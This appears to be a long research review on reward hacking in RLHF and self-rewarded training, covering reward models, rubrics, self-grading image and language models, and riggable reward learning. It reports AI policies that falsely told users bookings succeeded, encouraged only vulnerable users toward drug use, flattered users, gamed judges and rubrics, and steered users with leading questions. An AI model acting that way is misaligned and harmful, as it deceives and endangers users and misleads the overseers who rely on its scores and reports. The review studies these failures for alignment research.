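The reading result has a serious weakness. The paper's appendix says the task-specific reward model received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but doesn't list the passage. Other researchers later examined the published code and found that neither reward model received the passage while the policy trained. The policy usually received only the passage's opening. They had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

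Without access to the story, the policy has almost no way to give a correct answer, and the reward model has almost no way to reward one for being correct. Training could therefore improve almost nothing but persuasion. In the four-answer example, this corresponds to graders who can't detect any mistakes.

The critics then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but this time it didn't. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference,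 and nobody has separated their effects. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment.

The original team replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited. The first point is fair, because hurried graders exist, but they can still look something up, and this reward model could not. The experiment is evidence about feedback given without any way to check the facts, which is narrower than the "standard RLHF pipeline" the paper describes.

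The measurements of the evaluators are still valid because the evaluators had the passage, and they approved many more wrong answers after training. The control run also suggests that the shortened inputs don't explain everything, since it presumably used the same inputs but made wrong answers much less persuasive. The study can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is the stronger of the two, because its reward came from running the code and closely matched what evaluators did. However, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code regardless of the reward.

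### What happens when users do the grading?

Unlike most paid annotators, users judge answers about their own lives and beliefs, and their messages contain a good deal of information about them that the policy can use. Reward errors are therefore likely to favor sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A user with a false belief may sincerely give a high rating to an answer that agrees with it.

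Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this using other language models as simulated users, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. After each round, they trained it on the rated conversations and collected new ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the policy to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the policy learned to encourage them to give in. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, although it was already quite agreeable before training. Williams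 and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from earlier training on text.

In the drug-use setting, not every user would realistically reward encouragement, so the researchers made only some users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage drug use among those users while giving the others sound advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

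A hypothetical example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 20% of sound ones, while other users give one to 10% of harmful replies and 80% of sound ones. A policy that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up 78.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for one that harms everyone and 80.2% for one that harms only vulnerable users. Targeting them raises the overall rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. But in conversations with vulnerable users, harmful replies get a thumbs-up 70 percentage points more often than sound ones. If the policy can recognise those conversations, training pushes it strongly towards harm there but not elsewhere.

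The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering the training data worked better in some settings. Before training, GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

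Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

These experiments involved no real people, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn better ratings. The results therefore show how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how common the feedback is. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

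### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem with real users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

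A new reward can have this effect even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights are equal, the candid reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. The flattering reply scores higher whenever the primary signal's weight is below 60%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its actual weights in either account.

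The update passed several checks before launch. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old models, and the small group given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

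The A/B test was a poor check for this error because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the test were to be expected whether or not the answers had improved. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed labels from people the model wasn't flattering, and its expert testers were the closest it had to such people.

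The case shows that such a habit can reach a widely used product, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the new reward. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Do model graders also reward appearance?

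Process reward models are meant to judge more than how an answer looks, so they score each step of a solution instead of only the final result. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, using only the scores from one such model, Skywork-1.5B. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

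The researchers tested what the policy had learned by rewording its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, but the trained policy's solutions scored only 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, so it probably came from the content and layout of the steps, such as elaborate working that led nowhere. It doesn't show better reasoning, because almost none of the answers were right. The effect of rewording was surprisingly large, since in a separate test it changed the scores of most ordinary solutions by less than 0.1. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that training found wordings that ordinary solutions seldom contain. The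 experiment is also a hard case, because such a small policy rarely solves AIME problems, which left training with few right answers to reinforce.

A second process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed differently. It checks each step for mistakes, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its worst step. The policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so it earned the full reward, and accuracy fell to zero.

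When a question has no answer key, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that question. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and the researchers counted how many all three rejected.

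| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of new credits, not of all credits. The wrong share can rise because the policy exploits the judge more, or because it runs out of real improvements to make. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong, and the number of deserved credits later falls from 60 to 20, the wrong share rises to 67% although the number of wrong credits hasn't changed. Either way, the reward has stopped tracking quality. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, support this. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

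The judges' mistakes show how an answer can look right without being right. In 33% of them, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic. In 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked model judges for an overall verdict without a rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria were about whether something was present, so a longer answer with more claims meets more of them. The judges without a rubric are also models and may have their own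 biases, so this result needs support from human judges.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) evaluates a medical policy using criteria from physicians that played no part in training. As the policy met more of its training rubric, its answers became less appropriate by the physicians' criteria than the untrained model's. In one example, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper attributes the decline to adding up points. If a rubric gives one point for telling the reader to call an ambulance and one for each of nine minor facts, an answer that leaves out the ambulance can still score 9 out of 10. When the researchers grouped the same rubric criteria so that an answer earned credit only for meeting a whole group, they recovered a third of the lost quality. Making answers shorter recovered almost none, so length wasn't the main cause.

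### Do better-informed graders remove the problem?

A natural remedy is to use a judge that reasons before it decides. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this by treating one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and training smaller judges on its preferences. Policies soon exploited the judges that answered immediately, while those trained against reasoning judges did well even when the gold judge evaluated them.

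They did well because they had learned to write outputs that deceived the gold judge too. The same outputs deceived the judges of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, where Gupta and Joshi report a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, overoptimisation eventually lowered the gold reward, but here the gold reward stayed high, so a developer watching it would have had no warning.

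More judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine frontier judges made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Judging also gets harder as policies improve. In another study they review, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Part of the drop may be because strong models fail mostly on hard problems. The study also compared different models rather than following one policy through training.

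Giving a grader information it lacked has worked better than making it more skilled at judging the same text. In the rerun of the reading task, accuracy improved only when both models had the whole passage. A policy trained with rubrics whose writers had a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one. In both cases, the new information concerned whether the answer was right. The filter in the booking task, by contrast, could recognise a false claim of success but was much worse at recognising a misleading doubt about the weather, and the policy moved from making false claims to raising misleading doubts.

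Giving graders better information doesn't remove the reward for looking right. Suppose that in the four-answer example, better-informed graders add 2 to the score for being right instead of 0.5, while being convincing still adds 1.5. Most of them now prefer a right but unconvincing answer to a wrong but convincing one. If the policy can find the right answers, training raises its accuracy from 50% to 98%, and convincing mistakes fall from 25% of all answers to under 2%. But 95% of the remaining mistakes are convincing, the same share as with the less informed graders, so a reader is no more likely to notice any given mistake.

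## Does retraining on the policy's own outputs correct a reward model or corrupt it?

Retraining a stale reward model adds labels on the policy's current outputs, as continued labelling did in the Atari experiments. This is risky because the policy determines which outputs get labels, and training has already pushed it towards outputs that the previous reward model scored highly, whether or not they deserved it.

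The effect of retraining depends mainly on who supplies the new labels. Suppose a reward model scores a confident wrong answer 1 point above a plain right one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that labellers will choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. The policy then produces many answers like these, and the developer refits the reward model on new comparisons of them.

| Source of the new labels | Labels for the wrong answer | Wrong answer's lead after refitting |
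|---|---|---|
| Judges with an answer key, who choose the right answer 73% of the time | 27% | −1 |
| Readers who can't check and like confidence | 73% | +1 |
| The reward model, labelling at random with its own predicted probabilities | 73% | +1 |
| The reward model, always choosing the answer it scores higher | 100% | Grows without limit |

Labels on fresh outputs correct a reward model only if they contain information the model doesn't already have. Judges with an answer key reverse the error, but the readers preserve it, even though every label is new. If the reward model samples labels from its own predictions, refitting changes nothing. If it always labels the answer it scores higher as the better one, no finite score gap fits the labels perfectly, so further training keeps widening the error.

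### How correct labels can lock in an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can fail even when every label is correct. One cause is that the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, as a one-dimensional version of their example shows.

Suppose answers differ only in their level of detail, y, and their true value is U(y) = 10e^(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model can fit only a straight line through zero, r(y) = wy. The policy maximises wy − 0.1y², where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it produces answers with y = 5w.

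If w starts at 0.3, the policy chooses y = 1.5. The reward model scores this answer 0.45, but its true value is 9.3, so retraining increases the slope w and the policy adds more detail. At y = 2 the answer is ideal, but the reward model still scores it only 0.8, so retraining increases w again and the policy moves past the best answer. With small updates, the process settles at about y = 3.96, where the score and the true value are both about 3.1.

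The reward model now correctly scores every answer the policy gives. It still scores the ideal answer 1.6 instead of 10, but the policy no longer produces that answer, so no new label corrects the score.

### The missing part of the gradient

Gauthier and colleagues describe retraining as a game between a leader and a follower. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, because developers refit its parameters φ to whatever the policy produces. If φ*(θ) denotes the refitted parameters, the policy's objective is

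F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Here J is the average score minus the KL penalty. The policy's parameters affect J directly, by changing the outputs, and indirectly, by changing the data that determine the next reward model. The chain rule separates the two effects:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the scoring rule as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the parameter-steering gradient. In it, dφ*/dθ measures how a change in the policy would alter the refitted reward model, and ∂J/∂φ measures how a change in the reward model would affect the policy's average score. Standard training programs compute only the first part.

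In the one-dimensional example, the ordinary gradient treats the slope w as fixed, so adding detail seems to help until the penalty outweighs the gain. But after a full refit to answers at y, the line passes through the true value there. A policy update that accounted for this refit would maximise U(y) − 0.1y², giving y = 1.94, close to the ideal.

The same reasoning applies to any reward model that fits absolute ratings by least squares and has a freely adjustable constant. After refitting, its average score over the policy's outputs exactly equals their average true reward, so maximising the refitted score is the same as maximising the true reward. This guarantee doesn't directly extend to models trained on comparisons, because comparisons determine only differences between scores. For those models, the exact steering term could also favour outputs whose labels raise the scores of the policy's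 other outputs, whether or not the higher scores are deserved.

### A correction for overrated outputs

The exact steering term requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues replace that matrix with the identity, use the reward model's current parameters, and consider only how training on an output would change that output's own score. For a reward model trained with squared error, the term becomes

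−(r − U) ‖∇φ r‖²

The first factor, r − U, is how much the reward model overrates the output. The second, the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters, measures how easily retraining can move that score. Their product times the learning rate is the change in score that one training step on the output would cause.

For instance, an output with a score of 3, a true value of 2 and a squared gradient norm of 4 has a correction of −4. If the policy's objective gives the correction a weight of 0.1, the output's effective reward falls from 3 to 2.6. An underrated output gets a bonus instead. In the example with detail, once the process has settled, an answer at y = 3.5 scores 2.8 but has a true value of 5.1, so the bonus draws the policy back towards the ideal.

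Gauthier and colleagues call training with this term "foresighted policy optimisation". Developers don't know U, so the paper also proposes an estimate that doesn't need it: the difference between an output's scores under the two latest versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the output was probably overrated.

The estimate is only as accurate as the labels used for retraining. If the labels come from readers who prefer confident answers, retraining raises the scores of those answers and the correction adds a further bonus. Foresight can stop a policy from exploiting scores that the next labels would correct, but it can't stop the policy from satisfying mistaken graders.

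### What the experiments on steering show

The main toy experiment used outputs described by ten numbers, a known true reward and a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary retraining first moved the policy towards the best output and then away from it. With the correction, which used the true reward in this test, the policy settled close to the best output. The difference held across five random seeds.

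Ordinary retraining largely stopped failing when the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Keeping every past label also let the smaller reward model approach the best output, presumably because old labels preserve what it learned about outputs that the policy has stopped producing. Keeping only the latest 500 labels did not reliably help. Enlarging the reward model and keeping all labels are both simpler than the correction. Production reward models are far larger than these, but human preferences are also far more complicated than a single peak, so a reward model's size alone doesn't show that it is large enough.

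The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, so refitting has a unique answer. Neural network losses generally don't have this property. Gauthier and colleagues examined the curvature at 81 points in the toy run and found at least one downward-curving direction at each. Even so, the simplified correction pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version that used the full curvature matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. The approximation therefore works well in this setting, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case.

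The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. Each round also retrained the last layer of a small reward model on the selected answer. A frozen copy of the same Llama model served as the oracle, or source of true preferences, and favored answers to which it assigned higher probability. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained policies' answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

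| Correction used | Wins over ordinary retraining | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the oracle | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% figure probably overstates the value of foresight, because that version used the oracle when choosing among the eight answers, whereas ordinary retraining used only the reward model's scores. It also favoured answers to which the original Llama model assigned high probability, which by itself helps keep a policy near its starting point.

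The 54.6% win rate is a fairer test of the method, but the evidence is weaker. If the two policies were equally good, the corrected one would still have a 2.9% chance of winning at least this often, and each policy came from a single training run. The estimate was quite accurate, matching the oracle in about 93% of cases on whether the reward model was overrating an answer. The win rates compare trained policies with each other, so they don't show whether ordinary retraining left Llama worse than it started.

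### Image generators that grade themselves

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, an outside source labelled the data. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, study training without one. Their models use much of the same network to produce and interpret images, so a model can score its own images by estimating whether they match the prompt. This removes the need for a separate judge, but training can then change how the model scores images as well as how it generates them.

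Chen and Pan distinguish two ways the score can go wrong. The policy can exploit the judge's existing mistakes, or training can alter the judge by changing weights it shares with the generator. Only exploitation is possible when the judge is frozen, but both are possible when it shares weights. Chen and Pan tested each kind of judge with each of two scores. The semantic score measures whether the image matches the prompt, and the denoising score measures how well the model can restore the image after adding noise to it.

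They ran each combination with five random seeds on the Scale-RAE model. The table gives the change in score on GenEval, a separate benchmark of how well images follow prompts.

| Score used as reward | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Denoising | −0.3 points | −0.2 points |

The frozen judge couldn't change, so the 7.6-point loss must come from exploitation. The images still looked normal and varied, but they departed from their prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. A check for broken or repetitive images would have missed this. The denoising score made the images less varied but caused almost no loss on GenEval, so self-scoring alone doesn't explain the failure.

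The extra loss with a shared judge suggests that training rewrote the judge, and a more direct test confirms it. Before training, Chen and Pan collected pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts. The frozen judge ranked the good image higher in about 81% of pairs throughout training. The shared judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The training program blocked the reward from adjusting the judge directly, but updates to the shared weights still changed how the model interpreted images as well as how it drew them.

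Freezing a judge stops training from changing it, but its scores can still become less reliable as the policy changes. Chen and Pan compared a frozen judge with an outside panel of three models trained on human preferences. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the rank correlation between the judge and the panel on the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of this drop could have occurred without any increase in the judge's error if training made the images more alike in quality. To explain the whole drop, however, the spread in quality would have had to shrink by about 84%, which seems unlikely because the images stayed so varied.

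The researchers then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on current images that it had labeled itself, then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The judge's own labels gave it no new evidence about which images matched their prompts.

Their repair addresses exploitation and rewriting separately. The judge changes along with the policy for the first 250 steps, and then a frozen copy does the scoring. From then on, the outside panel grades a few images, and its grades replace the frozen copy's scores for them. A controller sends the panel images that the shared judge, which is still changing, rates much higher than the frozen copy does. The controller also uses the panel's grades to adjust the scores of other images in the group. In one setting, it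 sends three of 12 images to the panel on about a quarter of steps, or about one image in 16 overall.

With that setting, the repaired method beat training in which an outside judge graded every image, on two benchmarks with each of two generators. When the judge graded only one image in 32, the method still scored higher in all four comparisons, though the evidence supports only the claim that it was no worse. The repaired method also scored each image at several levels of added noise, which gave the policy information that a judge of finished images couldn't provide, so these results don't mean that fewer outside grades are better.

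### Language models that vote on their own rewards

Language models can also supply their own rewards when no answer key exists. A common method is majority voting, in which the policy answers the same question several times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward the policy's confidence in its own text. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that both kinds of reward sharpen the model's initial preferences. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and two others 35% and 25%, majority voting pushes the first towards 100%, whether or not it is right.

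Sharpening can help at first. Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of attempts and another on 30%, and training makes it always give its most common answer. If that answer is right only for the first problem, the success rates move to 100% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study of three models in which this kind of training lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

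The early rewards can also be more accurate than the majority votes they are based on. Suppose the right answer is 12, but a model's eight attempts give 15, 15, 9, 10, 18, 20, 7 and 11. The vote selects 15, so the two attempts that gave 15 are wrongly rewarded. The other six attempts are also wrong and correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. If training then makes the model answer 15 in seven of eight attempts, the vote still selects 15, but only one reward in eight is correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

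That advantage disappears as the policy's answers converge. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' majority-voting runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% at the start to 48% about 260 steps later, while the measured reward rose throughout. In a separate study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every self-generated reward of this type that they tested on large training sets. Even the most stable settings collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps. The timing depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices. A model that is usually right when it is confident can improve for longer before the mistakes shared across its outputs become dominant.

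However, He et al. found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2. These results support brief training on a particular set of problems, but not indefinite self-improvement. The Qwen2.5-Math result is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the AIME problems before.

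It is less clear whether a self-generated reward should stay frozen. In one experiment that rewarded a model for its confidence, the policy began to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy remained stable for 150 steps. This is the reverse of the result with the image generators. But a changing scorer also collapsed when other researchers ran it for longer, so the first experiment may have ended too soon to show a collapse.

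### How much outside checking is enough?

A small amount of outside evidence can restore most of the performance lost by training on self-generated rewards. In one method that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy votes on an answer and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has to confirm it. One of the three models trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers. Each question needs only one proof, because the rewards for all its sampled answers depend on the same vote. The check doesn't have to be perfect, since only 84.5% of the answers this system accepted were correct. Some errors arise when the problem is mistranslated into the formal version that Lean checks.

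It also matters which questions get checked. In another study, the researchers used correct labels for 20% of the training problems, which prevented collapse when they chose the problems deliberately but not when they chose at random. This may be because many random labels go to problems where the majority answer is already right. One study found that the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of the problems in MATH-500. Labeling a random fifth of the problems would reduce that to about 20.7%, while using the same number of labels only where the majority was wrong would reduce it to 5.85%. Developers can't choose that precisely without knowing the answers, but even a rough way to identify doubtful questions makes each label more useful.

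Weak evidence can help in training if it isn't treated as final. One team checked answers with a software tool, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Majority voting that gave accepted answers extra weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding all rejected answers made results worse, probably because it also removed many correct ones.

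Methods that try to stabilise voting without outside evidence mostly delay the collapse. They can slow the policy's convergence on one answer, but they can't identify an error that nearly all of its attempts share.

A model can get outside evidence without a person or another model, by checking its own answers on problems where checking is easier than solving. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, for example, but multiplying 89 by 97 quickly confirms the answer. The multiplication can contradict an answer the model was confident about, whereas another vote usually can't. He and colleagues report more lasting gains with this kind of checking, but describe their evidence as preliminary.

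### Training one model to solve and to judge

Training every skill in the same weights can be unsafe even when the outside labels are correct. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 311 Python problems and set the rewards by running tests. In one version, the model also learned to choose the better of two of its programs and to repair programs that failed. All three tasks updated the same small set of added weights.

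Over six rounds, the combined version's success rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, while its score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. After five rounds, its KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times that of a version trained only to write programs. That version scored 79.6% on HumanEval, the same as before training, while the combined version scored 77.1%.

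This supports keeping a judge's weights separate, but it isn't an example of a corrupted reward, because the tests supplied every reward. Repair practice also counted 20 times as much as judging in the extra training, so it may have caused most of the change. The benchmark difference is about four of 164 problems, and each version had only one run.

### When joint updating improves the reward model

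Training a reward model jointly with the policy has sometimes improved the reward model, even without outside labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a method that updates a reward model on the policy's outputs using the reward model's own labels. An added component predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE labels answers as good if they score clearly above this average and bad if they score clearly below it, and discards the rest. It then retrains the reward model to separate the two groups further.

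Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The improvement was consistent across three reinforcement learning algorithms and more than one policy. Policies trained with the updated reward model also raised their win rate from 51.68% to 54.24% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares general answers and adjusts for length.

SAVE resembles the last row of the opening table, where the reward model always favours the answer it already scores higher. It probably helps that the reward model is first trained on outside preference data, so most of its clear judgements should be right, and that SAVE discards doubtful answers, which removes many likely mistakes. Learning from the clearer judgements may then make the reward model more consistent. But if the policy finds an answer that the reward model greatly overrates, SAVE treats it as a good example and raises its score further.

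SAVE's results and the failed refreshes of the image judge are less contradictory than they look. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed benchmark answers, while Chen and Pan measured agreement on the current policy's outputs, where optimisation concentrates the errors. A reward model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. SAVE's higher win rates suggest that this didn't happen to a harmful degree, but they don't rule it out in longer training.

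In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate AI system redesigns the reward every five training steps. It examines the policy's recent answers and their scores, looks for a likely fault, and proposes several changes to the criteria, how a judge scores them, or how the scores are combined. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its overall score, while a specific penalty can outweigh its other merits.

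The researchers' program then scores the same recent answers with the current reward and with each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if that proposal corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones largely unchanged and still distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. The last condition matters because the scores of later answers tend to bunch near the top of a fixed scale, which leaves GRPO few differences to reinforce. If no proposal meets all three conditions, the program keeps the current reward.

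Policies trained this way improved on their starting model by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay, and ranked first among the methods tested under all three judges. Unlike the self-refreshed image judge, this reward changes only after a comparison on fixed examples, and the system proposing the changes doesn't share the policy's weights. That system and the final judges are still AI models, so a preference they all share could enter the reward and pass every check.

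## Can a learner steer the process that defines its own reward?

A retrained policy affects its future reward through the outputs it submits for labelling. An AI system that asks a user what to do influences its reward more directly, because the wording of the question can change the answer.

Suppose a user chooses between two tasks, and the system receives a reward of 10 for doing task A on request and 4 for doing task B on request. If it asks a neutral question, half of users choose A, and its average reward is 7 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4). If it asks a leading question, 90% choose A, and its average reward is 9.4. Training on this reward favours the leading question, even though the developer included a question to find out what users want. The gain of 2.4 is the increase in the share of users choosing A (0.4) times the difference in reward between the tasks (6), so it would disappear if both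 tasks had the same reward.

The measured reward can rise even as users become worse off. Suppose that answers to the neutral question are accurate, that the leading question changes only the answers of users who want B, and that an unwanted task is worth nothing. Then, with the leading question, 50% of users want A and get it, 10% want B and get it, and 40% want B but get A. The true reward falls from 7 to 5.4, while the measured reward rises to 9.4.

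### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse learners that work out their reward function while already acting on it. A history, h, is the sequence of a learner's actions and observations. A learning process, ρ, takes a complete history and gives a probability for each candidate reward function, P(R | h, ρ). A policy π then has the value

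V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The history h affects this value through both R(h), which measures how well the learner has done according to reward function R, and P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function. A policy can therefore raise its value by doing a task better, or by producing a history that makes the reward function for an easier task more probable.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

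| Child's belief | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be banker or doctor | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

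A learning process is uninfluenceable if a fact about the environment settles the reward function and the learner's actions can only reveal that fact. In symbols, there must be a rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

Here P(μ | h) is the learner's updated belief about which environment it is in. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact.

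A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner ends up with is the same under every policy:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R does not depend on π

The same must hold from any point partway through a history. When the parents answer independently, the average is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whichever parent the child asks. When the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the average is the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable. The leading question also makes learning riggable, because it moves the average from equal shares of A and B to 90% A and 10% B.

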